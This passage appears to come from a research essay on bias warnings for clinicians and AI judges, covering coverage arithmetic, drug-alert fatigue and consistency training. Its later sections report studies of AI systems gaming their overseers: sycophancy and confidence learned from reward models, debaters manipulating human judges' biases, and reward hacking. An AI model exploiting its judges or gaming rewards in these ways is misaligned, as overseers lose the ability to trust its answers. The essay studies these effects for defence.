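| Worst end of the confidence interval (15 points) | 39% | 50% |

If an incomplete list does no harm, a list that covers any cases is better than no aid. But it has to cover about one case in six to be better than the generic prompt, which takes less work to write and applies to every complaint.

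A list of 17 causes of breathlessness, written by someone who knows emergency medicine, could probably meet even the strictest of these coverage thresholds. Diagnosis lists can therefore be useful without being complete. Bias lists need higher coverage because they help less when they do cover the problem. If a list gains G points on the cases it covers and loses L points on the others, it breaks even at a coverage of L ÷ (G + L). With a loss of three points, break-even coverage is 12% if the gain is 23 points and 50% if the gain is three. In Sibbald's 2019 trial, the bias list named both biases that the ECGs were designed to cause, but it still produced no significant gain.

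It is also hard to estimate how much of the problem a list of biases covers. Anchoring was the most common bias in Croskerry and Campbell's review of 30 diagnostic failures, but it made up only 16 of the 168 biases they identified, fewer than one in ten. It looks far more important when counted by patient, because it could have been present in as many as 16 of the 30 cases. But the cases averaged between five and six biases each, and it is unclear from the review whether removing one would have changed the diagnosis.

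For AI judges, the best short list of biases depends on the model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measured how often a planted bias turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. OpenAI's o4-mini was most vulnerable to longer answers (30.5%) and to statements of the writer's race (25.5%). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was most vulnerable to attractive formatting (22.1%) and to claims about what the majority preferred (19.5%).

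If all twelve biases were equally common, a list of o4-mini's two worst would cover about 35% of the errors that these biases cause in o4-mini, but only about 20% of those they cause in Claude. Both models are now old, and their successors will have different weaknesses. A hospital that kept its list of warnings when it changed models could lose much of its coverage without noticing.

### What each extra warning costs

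The obvious remedy for low coverage is a longer list. However, each added warning also affects the cases in which its bias is absent. Its net effect on accuracy is roughly

p × g − (1 − p) × h − a,

where p is the share of cases in which the bias is present, g is the gain in those cases, h is the harm from overcorrection in all the others, and a is the accuracy lost because the reader has less attention for everything else.

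Suppose a warning corrects the answer in 20% of cases where its bias is present, makes the answer wrong in 1% of cases where the bias is absent, and lowers accuracy by a further half a percentage point through lost attention. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases using these invented numbers.

| Share of cases with the bias | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled by overcorrection | Answers lost through divided attention | Net change in correct answers |
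|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 5 | +27 |
| 10% | 20 | 9 | 5 | +6 |
| 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 5 | −4.5 |
| 1% | 2 | 9.9 | 5 | −12.9 |

With these numbers, a warning does more good than harm only if the bias it targets occurs in more than about 7% of cases. Even without overcorrection, the threshold would be 2.5%. Twenty rare biases, each present in 1% of cases, could together cause as many errors as one that is present in 20%. Yet each of the twenty warnings would do more harm than good, so a longer list of warnings would not help.

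A longer list probably strains attention more, because every new item competes with more useful items already there. A model doesn't get tired, but it may still gain less from a long list. Claude gained less when Yin and colleagues defined all seven biases than when they defined only the one that applied. The harm from overcorrection can also be much larger than 1%, as the losses of about 20 points on some biases in *CogBias* suggest.

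Warnings can do more good than harm if they appear only when something in the case makes them relevant. Suppose that software could pick out 50 of the 1,000 cases, including eight of the ten affected by a rare bias. Showing the warning only in those 50 would correct 1.6 answers, turn about 0.4 from right to wrong, and lose about 0.25 more by taking up attention, for a small net gain. But the designer would still have to know that the bias exists and which features of a case signal it.

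### Alerts that doctors override

Nobody has measured the attention that bias warnings take up over months of clinical work. The closest evidence comes from prescribing software, which interrupts a doctor when two drugs may interact or a dose looks too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

Override rates are often very high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 interaction alerts in one hospital, of which doctors overrode 92%. The same article reports rates of 58% to 95% in early studies and 91% to 96% in the most recent ones, so the problem remains after two decades.

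Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded with work and uninformative alerts, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. A long list of biases could add to the overload, and clinicians may stop noticing "beware of anchoring" if it appears beside every diagnosis. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who get into the habit of dismissing false alerts may also dismiss a true one.

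Cutting the number of alerts seems to help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which later proved clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and rebuilt it with more selective criteria. This reduced the number of alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept the rest.

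Override rates are not always high. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* found that physicians in Saudi Arabia overrode only 22% to 29% of alerts, depending on the type of visit, in a sample of 46,212. Alerts aimed at particular patients can also have lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down.

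An override can be the right decision. Clinicians overrode 60% of the painkiller alerts when the patient's record showed earlier use of such a drug, but only about 4% when it didn't. They may have judged that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it again. Likewise, a doctor who dismisses the warning "beware of anchoring" may have good reasons for her first impression, and we can't tell from the override rate alone how often that is the case.

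Drug alerts also probably have an advantage over bias warnings because they are easier to check. A doctor can look up whether the two drugs named in an interaction alert interact, but she can't look up whether anchoring has affected her judgment.

### When training rewards a system for persuading its judge

Leaving pulmonary embolism off a hospital's checklist for breathlessness doesn't make the condition more common. But if developers train an AI system on its overseers' approval, the errors those overseers make may change depending on what their checklist contains.

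Developers often train language models by asking reviewers which of two answers they prefer. They use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts what people will like, and then train the language model to score well on it. If reviewers tend to favour confident answers, training can make the model sound more confident without making it more accurate. A warning might teach reviewers to discount confidence, but training would then reinforce whatever else still wins their approval, including features that are not on any list of biases.

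The coverage formula assumes that c stays fixed. Under this kind of training, c can fall because the model's remaining errors are increasingly ones the warnings don't cover. The average over all cases then becomes less informative, and accuracy moves towards its value on uncovered cases.

Researchers disagree about how strongly training has this effect. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Shapira and colleagues showed formally that optimising a model against a learned reward can amplify biases in people's preferences. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared versions of three open models saved after each stage of training, and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly before developers train on preferences, from the initial training on large amounts of text and the training on examples of good answers that follows. *Locating Sycophancy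 Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* attributes some of the disagreement to measurement, since a model may change its answer either because a user's claim influences it more or because its original answer was less firm.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a persuasive system could exploit human judges. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Its proponents hope that false claims will be harder to defend than true ones. Liu and colleagues had models debate which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story, and rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

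Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers used four kinds of manipulation, with estimated effects between 7.1 and 11.1 points. No single kind had a statistically significant effect, and the researchers found no evidence that the four differed in strength.

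If the four really are about equally effective, a warning about one of them would achieve little against a system trained to win. Even if the warning worked perfectly, training could favour another of the four, and verdicts would shift almost as much.

Few judges could have supplied the missing warning themselves. Of those who saw a manipulated debate, 30% could afterwards identify the side that had used manipulation, and 11% could identify the kind. Those who identified the side were less likely to vote for it than the other participants were (48% against 63%). Recognising manipulation may protect people, but participants identified the side after voting, and those who had already rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased.

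Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the average effect of such rewriting is probably smaller than the one they measured. They also told the models to use these strategies, so the result shows that human judges are vulnerable, but not that a model trained on their verdicts would find the same weaknesses.

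Speaking order may have mattered more than any of the four manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every version of each story, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

Developers can respond by searching for what their reward models favour and then training against it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) analysed 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six suspicious preferences, such as one for prestigious-sounding language. Further training against these preferences made three reward models more robust on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability. This shortens the time between a weakness appearing and being repaired. But if a language model then learns to exploit something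 new, the developers have to search again.

### Training that carries over to unlisted biases

Training could get around the limits of a list if a model that learned to resist one bias also resisted others. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They first had it answer questions normally. Then they added a remark from the user suggesting a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to reason as it had without the remark. The training didn't require correct answers, because the model's own unbiased responses served as the target.

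They then tested the model on new questions, using the bias from training and eight others. The table shows how much more often the model gave the biased answer when the cue was present than when it was absent. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how often the model changed its answer. A control model had the same amount of further training on its own answers, but without biasing remarks.

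| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An earlier example has a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square marks one option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| An irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| The outcome of a bet makes it look wise or foolish | 34% | 33% | 25% |
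| The model must explain a wrong answer attributed to it | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| The prompt contains a flawed argument | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The order of two options changes | 51% | 48% | 49% |

The training reduced the targeted bias by 86% and the eight others by an average of 37%. The control training reduced those eight by 12%, so only part of the carry-over came from learning to ignore the user's remarks. When the training examples used a single wording of the remark instead of many, the average reduction on the eight other biases fell to 20%.

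No warning in a prompt has shown this kind of benefit for biases it does not describe. However, the carry-over from training was very uneven, and nobody could have predicted the pattern from the names of the biases. The benefit was almost absent for flawed arguments and for the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that reordering the options gives the model no specific text to ignore, while a flawed argument leads it to copy faulty steps instead of pulling it towards a particular answer. If so, the training may protect models least from the persuasive arguments that a debating system would produce.

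Later researchers improved the method but did not test how far it carries over to different biases. Irpan, Turner and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). Han, Fujimoto and colleagues trained the model on its own latest responses to the biased prompts, instead of having it copy answers it had produced before training (*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, 2026). Across three models, this cut how often they adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older method cut it to 11.2%. Both studies used new test questions, but the cue was still a user suggesting a wrong answer.

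Han and colleagues argue that the older method tends to make models memorise the surface form of their training examples. That is a reason to doubt that Chua's 37% would hold for other models and biases. The detector that Yin and colleagues tested was also unreliable on biases it had not been trained on.

Consistency training also needs a version of the prompt that the model answers well. If the prompt contains a user's invented remark, the developer can create that version by deleting the remark. The record of the patient with lung disease has no such version, because without her wheezing and history the model would be diagnosing a different patient.

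Consistency training may even worsen sycophancy in a model that is already sycophantic most of the time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that several forms of consistency training reliably suppressed reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly, but amplified sycophancy, probably because the sycophantic responses varied much less. Consistency training strengthens whatever a model does most regularly, which may be the bias.

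*Debias It Yourself* offers more recent evidence that training on one bias can carry over to others, though for social stereotypes rather than biases such as anchoring. The researchers taught models step-by-step procedures from psychology, such as recognising a stereotype, considering why it may be wrong, and replacing it. A model that had practised only on gender also showed less bias on other dimensions, such as religion and age, with reductions of up to 14.8% (the article also gives this figure as percentage points). These are all stereotypes about groups of people, so the same procedure fits each with little change. Without guided self-revision, however, training brought only modest gains.

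### A generic check behind a short list

A designer could warn about the few most common biases and add a generic check for the rest. Yin and colleagues' results make this look promising. Their critic gained an average of 3.1 points when they told it the exact bias and 1.8 when they asked about "any systematic bias". If the specific warnings and the generic check each covered half of the cases, the expected gain would be about 2.5 points, more than the 2.1 from defining all seven biases.

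That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the judge knows when each specific warning applies and that the two checks do not interfere with each other. Yin and colleagues did not test the combination.

In Kämmer's experiment, students who received the generic prompt and a list that lacked the correct diagnosis did somewhat worse than students who received the prompt alone. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if people treat a printed list as complete. This is a reason to worry that an incomplete list may interfere with the protection the generic prompt should provide.

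Putting the generic check first might avoid this. The doctor would write down her own alternatives before she saw the list, so the list could add to her ideas without narrowing them. None of the trials has compared the two orders.

### Forcing functions that name no bias

A forcing function can work without a list of biases. If an interface hides the AI's diagnosis until the doctor has entered her own, it doesn't matter whether she would otherwise have anchored on the AI's answer, deferred to its confident tone or been impressed by its citations. In the cost formula, this step has a large p because it applies to many kinds of error, and the step doesn't get longer when someone discovers a new bias.

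In the meals experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing steps reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. A step that applies to every case could also make people reject good advice in many of them.

Deciding first also works only if the doctor's answer can differ from the AI's. If both mistake the cause of the patient's breathlessness for a flare-up, the interface shows that they agree, and the doctor may become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. A warning about pulmonary embolism could still help her.

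In other settings, the reviewer has no independent basis for a decision. The judges in Liu's debates had not read the detective stories, so they learned the facts only from the two debaters. The interface forced them to slow down by making them read every turn in order and wait a minimum time before moving on. The manipulation still shifted their verdicts, but the experiment had no group that could skip ahead, so it is unclear whether the delay reduced the effect. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. The more accurate judges may just have been better at the task, but directing judges to the physical evidence would not require a list of biases either.
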